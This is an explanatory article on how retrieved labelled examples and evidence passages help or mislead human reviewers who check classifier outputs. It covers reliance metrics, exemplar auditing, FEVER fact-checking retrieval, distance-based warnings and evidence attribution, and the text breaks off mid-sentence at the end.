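# Retrieved examples as a check on wrong classifier outputs: when they help human reviewers and when they mislead them

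## What the reviewer sees and how the review can go wrong

A classifier is a model that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as spam or not spam for an email, or true, false or unverifiable for a claim. A language model prompted to choose from a list of labels is a classifier in this sense. Where mistakes have serious consequences, many organisations leave the final decision to a human reviewer, who can override the classifier. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) uses the more common name "human-in-the-loop" for this role. Some review tools also search a store of text and show the results next to the classifier's answer for the reviewer to check it against. The retrieved text can expose a wrong answer, but it can also make a wrong answer look right.

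Suppose a company that sells kitchen appliances sorts customer messages into "safety hazard" and "ordinary complaint". A customer writes: "The kettle's handle gets so hot that I need a towel to pick it up." The classifier outputs "ordinary complaint". Under the company's rules this is a safety hazard, so the answer is wrong. Beside it the reviewer sees two earlier messages, with the labels that staff finally gave them:

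- "I burned my palm lifting the kettle because the handle was too hot." (Safety hazard)
- "The pan's handle heats up and I can't hold it without oven gloves." (Safety hazard)

The message about the pan is nearly the same complaint about another product, and the reviewer changes the label. Now keep the message, the classifier's answer and the reviewer, and swap the two retrieved sentences:

- "The kettle's lid is so stiff that I need a towel to open it." (Ordinary complaint)
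- "The kettle's handle is so short that I need two hands to pick it up." (Ordinary complaint)

Both are genuine messages with correct labels, and they share more wording with the new message than the first pair does, but they have nothing to do with heat. A reviewer with forty more messages to get through may well see two kettle complaints marked "ordinary" and accept the classifier's answer, even if the archive contains no errors.

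### Retrieved text and other kinds of support

Most tools find such messages by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent inputs, computed so that inputs the model treats as similar get similar lists. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. If the new message is at (2, 3), the burned palm message at (2, 4) and a complaint about late delivery at (5, 7), the distances from the new message are 1 and 5, so the burned palm message is its nearest neighbour. In *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025) take the embedding from inside a trained image classifier and fetch the closest training images with their labels. The images returned depend on which layer of the network the embedding comes from. For a photograph of a blue car, the early layers mostly returned pictures with similar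 colours, and the middle layers returned cars with a similar front. Messages that both mention a stiff lid match in the same way as pictures with similar colours.

The earlier customer messages are labelled examples, meaning past cases with a known correct label that resemble the case under review. The company could instead retrieve an evidence passage, a sentence or paragraph that bears on whether the label is correct. Its safety manual might contain the line "A handle that a customer cannot hold with a bare hand is a burn hazard." That line has no label and doesn't resemble a customer message, but it settles the case. An evidence passage can also mislead, even when it is true. The same manual might contain the line "The outer surface of a kettle becomes hot in normal use," which would push the reviewer towards the wrong answer.

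A single system can use both. Schmaltz and Beam (2020), in *Coarse-to-Fine Memory Matching for Joint Retrieval and Classification*, worked on FEVER, a fact-checking task in which a model must find sentences in Wikipedia and use them to label a claim true, false or unverifiable. Their system retrieves the Wikipedia sentences as evidence, and it can separately match each new decision to similar decisions on training claims with known labels. The Wikipedia sentences are about the claim itself, but the training claims bear on it only by analogy, so anyone who uses them has to judge whether the two cases are alike in the respect that matters. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts*, considered training examples a poor fit for text because this judgement takes effort.

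The source of each example's label also matters. In the loan-approval experiment of *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), participants saw the three nearest past applications with the AI's own prediction for each. A classifier that misjudges one hot handle may misjudge the others, and such a display would then repeat the error three times with no sign of a problem. The rule for choosing examples can also bias the display. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) deals with small sets of training examples chosen because they support the model's prediction. This makes sense for explaining the prediction, but when the prediction is wrong, the reviewer sees the strongest available support for the wrong label.

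The same screen often shows two other kinds of support that are not retrieved text. Feature highlighting marks the words in the input that drove the prediction. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes several ways to score the words. The simplest is to delete or mask each one and measure how much the output changes. In the kettle case, the highlighting might fall on "need a towel". This shows the reviewer what the classifier responded to but adds no information from outside the message.

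A written explanation is prose that a model generates to justify its answer, such as "The customer describes an inconvenience and reports no injury." This sounds sensible, and a reviewer who does not know the rule about bare hands has no way to fault it. Sun points out that an explanation can be readable and persuasive and still misrepresent how the model reached its prediction. By contrast, somebody wrote the line in the safety manual before the classifier received the message, so that line can contradict the classifier's answer.

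Research often treats labelled examples as a style of explanation rather than a separate kind of material. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024), for instance, compares "example-based" with "feature-based" explanations. Experiments also combine different kinds of material. In the fact-checking study *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), the screen showed a claim, the AI's verdict, a percentage for its certainty, and two evidence documents that opened at a click. Most conditions also included a written explanation.

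### Four outcomes, and what an average hides

Whatever is on the screen, the classifier is either right or wrong, and the reviewer either accepts its answer or rejects it.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier right** | Correct acceptance | Underreliance |
| **Classifier wrong** | Overreliance | Correct override, if the reviewer then picks the right label |

Overreliance is accepting the classifier's answer when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. In the kettle case, the first pair of messages led to a correct override and the second pair led to overreliance. The condition in the last cell matters only when there are three or more labels, because a reviewer can then spot an error without correcting it, for example by changing "true" to "false" for an unverifiable claim.

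The rate at which reviewers accept the classifier's answers is a poor measure of how accurate their final decisions are. Schoeffer and colleagues give an example with ten yes-or-no decisions in which the classifier is right on seven and the reviewer accepts seven answers. If those seven are the right ones, all ten final decisions are correct. If the reviewer instead accepts all three wrong answers and only four of the right ones, the acceptance rate is still 70%, but only four final decisions are correct.

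Average accuracy is more informative, but it can rise while reviewers catch fewer errors. Take 100 cases with two labels, in which the classifier is right on 80, and suppose a company adds retrieved text to its review screen:

| | Without retrieved text | With retrieved text |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 62 | 74 |
| Wrong answers overridden (of 20) | 12 | 8 |
| Correct final decisions (of 100) | 74 | 82 |

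Average accuracy rises by eight points even though reviewers now catch 40% of the classifier's errors, down from 60%. This happens because right answers outnumber wrong ones by four to one, so each percentage point gained on the right answers offsets four points lost on the wrong ones. With a classifier that is right 95% of the time, one point offsets nineteen. The better the classifier, the less average accuracy reflects how well reviewers catch its errors, which is the purpose of the review.

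A reviewer does not even need any ability to tell right answers from wrong ones for the average to improve. Schoeffer and colleagues prove this for two-label tasks and a classifier that beats chance. Let *p* be the classifier's accuracy and *A* the share of its answers that the reviewer accepts, at the same rate whether they are right or wrong. Expected accuracy is then

*A* × *p* + (1 − *A*) × (1 − *p*),

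which increases steadily with *A*. For a classifier that is right 70% of the time, a reviewer who accepts half the answers at random ends up at 50%, and one who accepts 90% of them ends up at 66%. Retrieved text that did nothing except make people more compliant would therefore pass a test based on accuracy alone.

Experiments with explanations show a similar split. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, with little net change. Many studies report "appropriate reliance", which *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) describes as agreeing with the AI when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong. This measure can also be an average over both kinds of case. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), it rose by two to four percentage points with written explanations, but correct overrides were 40.0% without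 them and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance.

### Comparing the decision with a first, unaided one

The four outcomes leave out what the reviewer would have decided alone. Somebody who accepts a right answer may have learned from it or may have held the same view all along. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this by asking for two decisions. The participant first labels the case unaided, then sees the AI's answer, and then keeps or changes the label. They compute two ratios from the cases in which the first decision and the AI differ in correctness:

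- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** = cases in which the reviewer began wrong, the AI was right and the reviewer switched to the right answer ÷ all cases in which the reviewer began wrong and the AI was right.
- **Relative self-reliance (RSR)** = cases in which the reviewer began right, the AI was wrong and the reviewer kept the right answer ÷ all cases in which the reviewer began right and the AI was wrong.

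Both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Here are ten invented cases:

| Number of cases | First decision | Classifier | Final decision | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Right | Right | Right | Neither |
| 3 | Wrong | Right | Right | RAIR, as a success |
| 1 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | RAIR, as a failure |
| 1 | Right | Wrong | Right | RSR, as a success |
| 2 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | RSR, as a failure |
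| 1 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Neither |

RAIR is 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75, and RSR is 1 ÷ 3, or 0.33. This reviewer usually takes good advice but gives up two of three correct judgements when the classifier disagrees. A plain count of overreliance would be three of the four wrong answers, since it includes the case in the last row. RSR excludes that case because the classifier did not change the reviewer's judgement.

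Because of this exclusion, neither ratio counts cases in which a retrieved example corrects an error that the reviewer and the classifier shared, which is about the most useful thing an example could do. For instance, the reviewer might first read the kettle message as an ordinary complaint, and the classifier might agree, before the message about the burned palm changes the reviewer's mind. Schemmer and colleagues exclude such cases deliberately because they see them as having more to do with collaboration than with reliance.

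The ratios also require a record of what the person decided before seeing the AI's answer, but Schoeffer and colleagues note that in many real settings the person sees that answer from the start. Researchers still disagree about which measures to use. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, of which ten reported RAIR and nine reported RSR.

### When the team beats both of its members

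Complementary performance means that the person and the classifier together do better than either does alone. Bansal and colleagues reviewed earlier studies in which explanations had improved people's decisions and found that the AI alone would have scored higher than the team. In an experiment on fake hotel reviews by Lai and a colleague, for instance, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the team 74.6% and the model alone 87.0%.

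Schemmer and colleagues require the team to do strictly better than both the reviewer alone and the classifier alone. In the ten cases, the reviewer's first decisions were right five times, the classifier was right six times, and the final decisions were right six times, so the team fell just short. If the reviewer had kept one more correct first decision, the team would have reached seven and met the requirement.

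A team beats its classifier if its correct overrides outnumber its cases of underreliance, in which reviewers reject a right answer. In the example with 100 cases, the classifier scored 80. Without retrieved text, the reviewers made 12 correct overrides and rejected 18 right answers, for a score of 74. With retrieved text, they made 8 correct overrides and rejected 6 right answers, for a score of 82. If the same people score 70 without the classifier, the retrieved text has produced complementary performance. However, four more of the classifier's errors now get through than before, so whether the company should be pleased depends on how serious those errors are.

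## Retrieving labelled examples and evidence sentences

Searches for labelled examples and evidence passages usually measure distances between embeddings. A large distance can also mean that the input is unlike the data the classifier was trained on.

### Finding the nearest labelled examples

Retrieving labelled examples usually takes four steps:

1. Run the trained classifier on every training case. Save the embedding from one of its inner layers, together with the correct label and the label that the classifier predicted.
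2. When a new case arrives, take its embedding from the same layer.
3. Compute the distance from the new embedding to each stored one.
4. Show the reviewer the nearest stored cases with their correct labels.

The embeddings come from the classifier, so the nearest case is the one the classifier represents most similarly, which may not be the one a person would find most similar.

One embedding per text is enough for a short customer message, but a hospital discharge note can run to thousands of words, and the nearest neighbour of a whole note gives little information about any single diagnosis in it. In *Exemplar Auditing for Multi-Label Biomedical Text Classification*, Schmaltz and Beam (2020) therefore store vectors for individual words, a method they call exemplar auditing. Their classifier assigns billing codes for diagnoses and procedures to discharge notes from a Boston-area hospital.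 Each code is a separate yes-or-no decision. The smaller version of the task has 50 possible codes, and a note has six of them on average.

The hospital's codes apply to whole notes, so the training data does not show which words justify a code. The classifier slides 3,100 pattern detectors, called filters, over the note, each covering one to five words at a time. It uses only each filter's strongest response to predict the codes. Schmaltz and Beam trace each strongest response back to its position in the note, which gives every word a score for every code. In one test note, the highest-scoring word for the high blood pressure code was "htn", a common abbreviation for hypertension.

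A word's vector has 6,200 numbers, which combine the filter responses around that word with the strongest responses from the whole note. To keep the store small, Schmaltz and Beam save only the vector of the highest-scoring word in each note for each code that the hospital assigned or the classifier predicted. When the classifier predicts a code for a new note, the system takes the highest-scoring word for that code and looks for the nearest stored vectors. For the word "high" in "high cholesterol", it found "hypercholesteremia" in a training note.

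Because the store holds both the correct label and the classifier's prediction, the system can look up four neighbours for each predicted code:

- the nearest true positive, where the classifier predicted the code and was right
- the nearest false positive, where it predicted the code and was wrong
- the nearest false negative, where it missed a code that belonged to the note
- the nearest true negative, where it correctly left the code out.

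If the false positive is the closest of the four, the classifier has already made a mistake on similar text. In one published example, the classifier assigned a code wrongly, and the nearest stored case was an earlier wrong assignment of the same code.

### Sending poor matches to a person

A raw distance between two lists of 6,200 numbers is hard to interpret, so Schmaltz and Beam convert the four distances into shares that add up to 1, with larger shares for closer cases. Four equally distant neighbours would get 0.25 each. They suggest sending a predicted code to a person if its nearest neighbour is not a true positive or has a low share.

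One test note mentioned hemodialysis, a treatment that filters the blood, and the classifier predicted the code for it. The true negative was nearest, with a share of 0.38, followed by the true positive with 0.26. The nearest vector belonged to a word just before "cvvhd", the abbreviation for a related treatment, in a training note that did not have the hemodialysis code. The rule sends this case to a person for review. The classifier was right, so the review would have taken some time without changing the result.

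The same note shows how a close match can mislead. The classifier predicted the code for inserting a breathing tube, based on the word "intubation" in the list of procedures. The hospital had used a code for mechanical ventilation instead, so the prediction counts as wrong. But the nearest neighbour was a true positive with the same word in the same kind of list, so a reviewer who saw it would have had little reason to object.

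Schmaltz and Beam also measured how software would perform if it accepted only the codes that pass the rule. They report precision (the share of accepted codes that are correct) and recall (the share of correct codes that the software accepts). The counts below are calculated from those figures, per 100 codes that belong to the test notes.

| Codes that the software accepts | Right codes accepted | Wrong codes accepted | Precision |
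|---|---|---|---|
| All predicted codes | 59 | 18 | 76.5% |
| Nearest neighbour is a true positive | 50 | 14 | 78.4% |
| The same, with a share above 0.4 | 21 | 3 | 87.1% |
| The same, with a share above 0.6 | 2 | Fewer than 1 | 98.4% |

The basic rule holds back only 4 of the 18 wrong codes, along with 9 right ones. Requiring a share above 0.4 holds back 15 of the wrong codes but also 38 right ones, so the reviewer has to check 53 codes. Neither version helps with the 41 codes the classifier missed, because the search starts from a predicted code.

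### Searching for evidence and choosing a label

The FEVER system from Schmaltz and Beam uses a single model, in three searches, to find Wikipedia sentences and label a claim. Before the first search, a simple comparison with article titles narrows Wikipedia to about 300 sentences per claim.

In the first search, the model embeds the claim and each sentence separately, then keeps the 100 sentences nearest to the claim. It can reuse a sentence's embedding for other claims, which saves a lot of computation. But it never processes the claim and a sentence together, so it tends to pick sentences that only share the claim's topic. For the claim "Charles de Gaulle was a leader in the French Resistance," the top result was a general description of the French Resistance. The sentence that confirms the claim, in which he "emerged as the undisputed leader of the French resistance", came fifteenth.

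In the second search, the model processes the claim joined to each of the 100 sentences. This is more accurate but requires a new computation for every pair, so the first search has to shorten the list. The sentence about de Gaulle's leadership rose to second place. Across the development set, the share of claims with complete evidence at the top of the list rose from 37.8% after the first search to 74.1% after the second.

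The third search picks the label. The system joins the claim to the best few sentences and makes three versions of the combined text, which begin with "Supports", "Refutes" and "Unverifiable". It then chooses the label of the version whose embedding is nearest to the claim's.

The system labelled 70.42% of the claims in the hidden test set correctly. A larger language model that saw only the claims reached 57%, and the best system of the time, a pipeline of several models, reached 76.85%. FEVER's stricter score counts a true or false label only if the retrieved sentences include a complete set of evidence. The system got 63.95% on that score, so for about one claim in fifteen it gave the right label without retrieving all the evidence a reviewer would need to confirm it.

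A broader first search improved the evidence much more than the labels. When Schmaltz and Beam kept 100 sentences instead of 3, label accuracy on the development set rose from 67.67% to 73.49%, while the stricter score rose from 50.71% to 66.85%. A team that tuned such a system only for label accuracy could narrow the search to reduce computation and not notice that reviewers often weren't shown the decisive sentence.

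### Distance as a warning sign

The second search gives a distance between the claim and its evidence, and the third gives a distance for the chosen label. Schmaltz and Beam tried accepting an answer only if both distances were below their averages for correct training cases. They tested this rule on 717 claims from a set by Schuster and colleagues, in which annotators had rewritten either the claim or the Wikipedia sentence to reverse the correct label. One rewritten sentence calls the television series *Bones* "an American cuisine". Its distance in the second search was 190, compared with an average of 0.49 for correct training cases.

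| Test claims | Accuracy on all claims | Accuracy on accepted claims |
|---|---|---|
| Altered set | 60.8% of 717 | 75.8% of 343 |
| Altered set, rewritten evidence only | 50.4% | 66.2% of 204 |
| Altered set, rewritten claims only | 81.6% | 89.9% of 139 |
| Ordinary development set | 92.6% of 16,664 | 92.1% of 6,488 |

On the altered set, the warning caught many of the classifier's mistakes. The figures imply that the classifier was right on only about 47% of the 374 claims set aside, no better than guessing between two labels. Even so, about 83 wrong answers passed without a warning. On the ordinary claims, the same rule set aside 61% of cases, and accuracy did not improve. Distance identified unfamiliar inputs but not the classifier's mistakes on familiar ones. At the kettle company, a rule like this might flag complaints about a new type of product but let through a misclassified routine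 message.

Schmaltz has since developed the idea further. Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Universal Verification*, starts from the finding that stored training cases can closely reproduce a classifier's predictions. Where the two disagree, the classifier tends to be unreliable. The newer method combines three signals:

- **Similarity (*q*)** is a count. Starting from the nearest training case and moving outwards, it counts cases that the classifier labelled correctly and that have the same label as its current answer. It stops at the first case that fails.
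- **Distance (*d*)** runs from 1 for a very close nearest neighbour to 0 for one farther away than any seen in a separate set of labelled cases.
- **Magnitude (*z*)** is the classifier's own score for each label.

The probability of label *i* is then

(2 + *q*)^(*d* × *zᵢ*) ÷ the sum of (2 + *q*)^(*d* × *z*) over all labels.

Suppose a classifier scores "ordinary complaint" at 2 and "safety hazard" at 0. The standard formula, which uses only these scores, gives "ordinary complaint" a probability of 88%. The new formula gives different values depending on the neighbours:

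| Matching neighbours in a row (*q*) | Distance signal (*d*) | Probability of "ordinary complaint" |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 99% |
| 0 | 1 | 80% |
| 8 | 0.1 | 61% |
| 8 | 0 | 50% |

Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, adds a cut-off that aims for at least 95% accuracy among accepted answers, both for each predicted label and for each true label. The remaining cases can go to a more expensive model or to a person. With a small language model, Phi-3.5, the method accepted about 68% of movie reviews and was right on 99% of those. When Schmaltz applied it to social media posts after training only on movie reviews, it accepted fewer than 2% of the posts, and those answers were right. Accepting every answer to which Phi-3.5 itself gave at least 95% probability would have let through about 96% of the posts, with only 78% of those answers correct.

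The stricter method avoids many errors here, but it leaves almost all the cases for someone else to decide. *Supervised Fine-tuning for Geometry-aware Instruction-following* (Schmaltz, 2025) reports the same pattern in a small study of whether a language model had followed an instruction to reorder the last three words of a sentence. The target was 99% accuracy. For one fine-tuned version of Phi-3.5, the method accepted 9% of the cases from ordinary Wikipedia sentences, all correctly, and none from sentences of 60 words.

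### Matching relations and updating the store

To find similar training cases for the FEVER system, Schmaltz and Beam compare difference vectors, which show how an embedding changes when the system adds the evidence to the claim. Comparing the claims directly would mostly find claims about similar topics. For example, a claim at (1, 4) on its own and (3, 5) with its evidence has the difference vector (2, 1). A second claim that moves from (7, 2) to (9, 3) has the same difference vector, although the two claims are far apart. The real vectors combine the differences from the second and third searches.

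The retrieved examples often share a pattern with the input but not a subject. One input paired the false claim that the novelist Anne Rice was born in Japan with a sentence placing her birth in New Orleans. The system retrieved a false claim that the actor Emma Stone was born in Taiwan, paired with a sentence placing her birth in Arizona. Both pairs contain the same kind of contradiction, but a reviewer would still need the sentence about New Orleans to judge the claim about Rice.

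Reviewers can also use labelled examples to correct a classifier's behaviour without retraining it. Schmaltz and Beam added a batch of altered claims and evidence, with correct labels, to the store. Whenever a rewritten Wikipedia sentence appeared in a separate test set, the system replaced the classifier's answer with the label of the nearest example from the new batch. Accuracy on claims with rewritten evidence rose from 52.5% to 67.1%, and accuracy on all 712 test claims rose from 70.8% to 78.1%.

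This result is less impressive than it looks because the system had information about which sentences the annotators had rewritten, and the new examples contained the same kind of rewriting as the test. A much cruder rule, which reversed the classifier's answer whenever the evidence was rewritten and a distance was large, reached 76.4% with no new examples. The experiment still shows that staff could correct a recurring error by adding labelled cases to a store, provided the system can determine when to use them.

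Schmaltz and Beam did not test human reviewers in either 2020 study, so their figures show which answers a rule would accept or replace, but not whether people would make better decisions after seeing the retrieved text.

### Whether the retrieved text took part in the decision

Retrieved text is faithful to a decision if it helped produce that decision. The FEVER system's Wikipedia sentences meet this condition because the third search uses them to choose the label. The training notes in exemplar auditing normally do not, because the classifier chooses its codes before the search, and deleting the store would leave every code unchanged. Exemplar auditing can also use retrieved text to make the decision, as in the update experiment, where the stored example supplied the answer. Schmaltz's later method falls in between, because the neighbours change the probability but can change the top label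 only when the distance signal is 0.

A classifier can receive text as input and still be little influenced by it. When annotators rewrote the Wikipedia sentences, the FEVER system used the new sentences as input and was right only about half the time. Schmaltz and Beam suggest that the model may have stored facts about the subjects during training, such as that *Bones* is a television series. A reviewer who saw the rewritten sentence next to the answer could easily assume that the answer was based on it.

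Whether the classifier used the retrieved sentence matters only for some of the questions a reviewer might have. The reviewer can decide the kettle case from the safety manual's line about handles, even if the classifier never used it. But if a tool looks up that line afterwards and prints it beside a correct answer, the reviewer may conclude that the classifier applies the company's rule, and trust it the next time a case involves a hot handle.

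*Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for language models. It separates text that influenced an answer from text that is relevant to the question, and aims to find the relevant text. The models it studies choose from a fixed list of answers without writing any text. The document is already part of the input, so the task is to identify the right sentence or table row in it.

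Leave-one-out is a standard way to measure a sentence's influence. It works like the word-deletion method described earlier, but deletes whole sentences. If deleting a sentence lowers the probability of the chosen answer from 0.90 to 0.55, the sentence's score is 0.35. The method requires an extra run of the model for every sentence, and the typical test document had 36 sentences or rows. It also fails when two sentences state the same fact, because deleting either one changes nothing.

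Jevidence learns to predict the leave-one-out scores from the model's attention weights, which control how much each position in the text draws on the others. The model already computes these weights when choosing its answer, so the method adds only 2–7% to the running time, while leave-one-out takes more than 30 times as long. Training Jevidence required no human-marked evidence.

Cheng and colleagues tested the methods on 3,279 questions for which annotators had marked the relevant text. With their largest fine-tuned model, Jeff-1.1-Large, the top-ranked passage matched the annotators' choice on the following shares of questions:

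| Method | Top passage matches |
|---|---|
| Jevidence | 90.3% |
| ContextCite, which deletes many combinations of sentences | 86.4% |
| Leave-one-out | 78.4% |
| AT2, an earlier method based on attention | 54.9% |
| BM25, which matches words in the question | 39.2% |
| Random choice | 9.9% |

ContextCite did better than Jevidence on two of the eight models in the main comparison, but it was far slower.

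Jevidence beat the scores it learned from mainly on questions where deleting a single marked sentence did not clearly change the probability, such as those with repeated evidence or those that the model could answer without the document. It led by 20 to 30 percentage points on these questions, while on the rest the two differed by only 1.2 points for this model. Jevidence often found the relevant sentence even when deleting that sentence had little effect on the answer. It also found the relevant sentence on many questions that the model answered wrongly. That makes it promising for a reviewer who wants to check an answer, but a highlighted sentence is weak evidence of why the model gave that answer. Neither Schmaltz and Beam nor Cheng and colleagues tested reviewers.

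The AI company Perplexity released Locate in November 2026. According to Cheng and colleagues, Perplexity trained an add-on to its own classifier, using passages with known correct spans, and the add-on searches for evidence in a separate run from the one that produces the answer. At its default setting, Locate returned no text for more than 70% of the questions, so Cheng and colleagues had to lower its threshold to compare it with Jevidence. It then found the annotators' evidence about as often as Jevidence did.

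## When the retrieved text is right and the classifier's answer is wrong

A reviewer can use retrieved text to correct a wrong answer if the search finds a passage that settles the case and the reviewer reads it correctly where the classifier misread or ignored it. In the kettle case, the safety manual's line about handles could be that passage. If the search misses the passage, or the reviewer misreads it too, the wrong answer will probably stand.

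*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes a FEVER claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The system retrieved a Wikipedia sentence stating that the holiday honours those contributions. The language model generated reasoning that the claim was false, but gave the verdict "supported". An automatic check then found no passage that supported the claim and changed the verdict to "not enough information". Anyone who saw the retrieved sentence could easily have corrected the verdict.

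### Missing, misleading and misread evidence

When a classifier has retrieved text and still gets the answer wrong, the evidence can be at fault in two ways, or the classifier can be:

- **Missing evidence:** the search returned nothing that settles the case, or only part of what the decision requires.
- **Misleading evidence:** some of the text points to the wrong label, like the manual's line about hot outer surfaces. The decisive passage may or may not be next to it.
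- **Misread evidence:** the decisive passage is there, and the classifier drew the wrong conclusion from it.

Reviewers have the best chance of catching a wrong answer when the retrieved text is right and the classifier misread it. If the evidence is missing, they have to know the answer already or search again. If it is misleading, they also have to avoid being persuaded by it.

Elbakian and Carton (2025), in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, estimated how common each kind of error is when a language model itself picks the evidence out of a document. They tested GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 300 items from each of five datasets, including scientific claims, health claims and Wikipedia comments that might be personal attacks. The models quoted evidence, then chose a label. Annotators had already marked the relevant passages in each document.

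For every wrong label, Elbakian and Carton checked how much of the marked evidence the model had quoted. They also checked whether the model chose the right label when the prompt pointed out the marked evidence. The shares below combine their counts for both models and all five datasets, 507 errors in total.

| Marked evidence quoted | Label once the evidence was pointed out | Type of error | Share of errors |
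|---|---|---|---|
| Little | Right | Missing evidence | 22% |
| Little | Still wrong | Unclear | 16% |
| Most | Right | Misleading extra text | 31% |
| Most | Still wrong | Misread evidence | 31% |

The models had quoted most of the marked evidence in 61% of their errors, which looks promising for human review. But this share varied a lot between datasets. Missing evidence accounted for 40 of GPT-4's 55 errors on health claims and none of its errors on Wikipedia comments.

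The 61% is probably too high. A harmless comment has no marked evidence of an attack for a model to miss, so when a model calls one an attack, the error seems to count as one in which it found all the evidence. The same problem affects scientific claims that the document doesn't settle. When GPT-4 mislabelled a comment, only 18% of what it quoted matched the marked evidence, compared with 85% when its label was right. On the other three datasets, the models quoted most of the evidence in only 38% of their errors.

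Some of the errors on harmless comments would still be easy to correct. Elbakian and Carton imagine a model that removes a comment as a personal attack when the commenter was using a swear word to praise a restaurant's barbecue. A moderator who reads the quoted sentence can see that it attacks nobody, because in a task like this the quotation contains everything needed to judge the case.

### The reviewer's expected accuracy on wrong answers

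Take 100 wrong answers and suppose the reviewer sees complete evidence for 60 of them. If the reviewer gets 80% of those right and 30% of the rest, the expected number of correct final decisions is 48 + 12 = 60. In general, let *c* be the share of wrong answers that come with complete evidence, *r*₁ the reviewer's accuracy on those cases, and *r*₀ the reviewer's accuracy on the others. Then

expected accuracy on wrong answers = *c* × *r*₁ + (1 − *c*) × *r*₀.

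With only two labels, this is the rate of correct overrides. The next table shows how much the result would improve if either *r*₁ or *r*₀ rose by ten percentage points, starting from invented values of 80% for *r*₁ and 30% for *r*₀.

| Share with complete evidence (*c*) | Expected accuracy | Gain from raising *r*₁ | Gain from raising *r*₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 9 points | 1 point |
| 50% | 55% | 5 points | 5 points |
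| 20% | 40% | 2 points | 8 points |

The share with complete evidence matters most in this example. When it falls from 90% to 20%, the reviewer loses 35 points. Even a reviewer who never misread complete evidence would reach only 44% in the last row.

At that point, expected accuracy depends mostly on what reviewers do when the evidence is incomplete. Misleading text lowers *r*₀. If it cut *r*₀ from 30% to 10%, expected accuracy in the last row would drop to 24%. Reviewers who recognise that the evidence is incomplete and look elsewhere would raise *r*₀.

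Very little research measures *r*₁ and *r*₀ directly. The closest result is in *Agentic large language models improve retrieval-based radiology question answering* (Wind, Sopa and colleagues, 2025). One radiologist answered 104 questions unaided and got 51% right. The radiologist then answered them again with reports that an AI system had compiled from Radiopaedia, a radiology reference site, and got 68% right. The radiologist had judged the retrieved text relevant and free of incorrect or off-topic material for only 48 of the questions.

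This result suggests that retrieved text can help an expert a lot. However, it comes from one person who was seeing the questions for a second time, and the 68% covers all the questions, including those that were easy for AI models. The formula requires the accuracy on questions the classifier gets wrong, which may be harder for people too.

Reviewers with limited time can also choose which passages to read first. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?*, describe an application that requires both residency and employment. If the applicant is unemployed, misreading the proof of residency doesn't change the rejection. If the applicant has a job, the same mistake can reverse an approval. They trained a language model to identify evidence that could change a decision. It was right in 68% of cases, so it could help reviewers order the passages but not decide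 which ones to skip.

### How often the evidence is complete

Pavlíček and colleagues split fact-checking into four steps so that they could see where the evidence gets lost:

1. **Retrieval** returns passages that may bear on the claim.
2. **Search control** decides what to search for and whether to search again.
3. **Selection** picks at most eight passages for the language model to read.
4. **Judgement** produces a verdict, which a set of automatic rules then checks.

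The system checked each of 293 claims twice. About two thirds of the claims came from FEVER and its successor FEVER 2.0, and the rest were real-world claims from the AVeriTeC dataset. The judge was a small language model, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters. On the first run, the system searched a small store that contained only evidence chosen by annotators, and on the second, it searched about 21 million Wikipedia passages or a large archive of web pages.

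The table covers the errors on claims for which annotators had identified evidence, when the system searched once with both keywords and embeddings.

| What happened to the evidence | Small stores | Full stores |
|---|---|---|
| It was not in the store | 0 | 37 |
| The search missed it | 0 | 28 |
| Selection dropped it | 2 | 3 |
| The judge had all of it and the verdict was wrong | 56 | 20 |
| The system failed to produce a valid verdict | 4 | 2 |
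| **Total errors** | **62** | **90** |

The judge had complete evidence in 90% of the errors with the small stores, but in only 22% with the full stores. A company that tested its review tool on a small, tidy archive could therefore badly overestimate how many errors its reviewers can catch.

Part of this drop comes from a change in measurement. For the web archive, Pavlíček and colleagues counted evidence as complete if the judge received at least one passage from every page the annotators had cited, and many of those pages were not in the archive. The Wikipedia claims give a fairer comparison. The system made 27 errors on them with the small stores and 27 with the full one. The evidence was complete for 23 of the errors with the small stores and, based on the published totals, for between 14 and 20 of the errors with the full one.

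More searching barely helped. Two procedures that let the model generate follow-up questions found complete evidence for at most three more claims in each dataset, even though one of them called the model more than four times as often.

The count of 90 errors also excludes the Wikipedia claims whose correct label is "not enough information", because no passage can prove that label. With the full store, the system got 51 of those 65 claims wrong, almost always by answering true or false. To correct such an error, a reviewer has to notice that several passages on the right subject don't settle the claim.

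Complete evidence doesn't guarantee an easy correction either. With the small stores, the system answered "not enough information" for 33 claims labeled true or false, even though the judge had all the evidence. In 18 of these cases the automatic rules had replaced the judge's verdict, and in the other 15 the judge gave that answer. One claim was that *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* is a horror film, and the retrieved passage described it as science fiction. The annotators took that as proof that the claim was false, but the judge did not. A careful reviewer might well agree with the judge, since a film can be both.

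Other studies put the share of wrong answers with complete evidence anywhere between these extremes, or lower:

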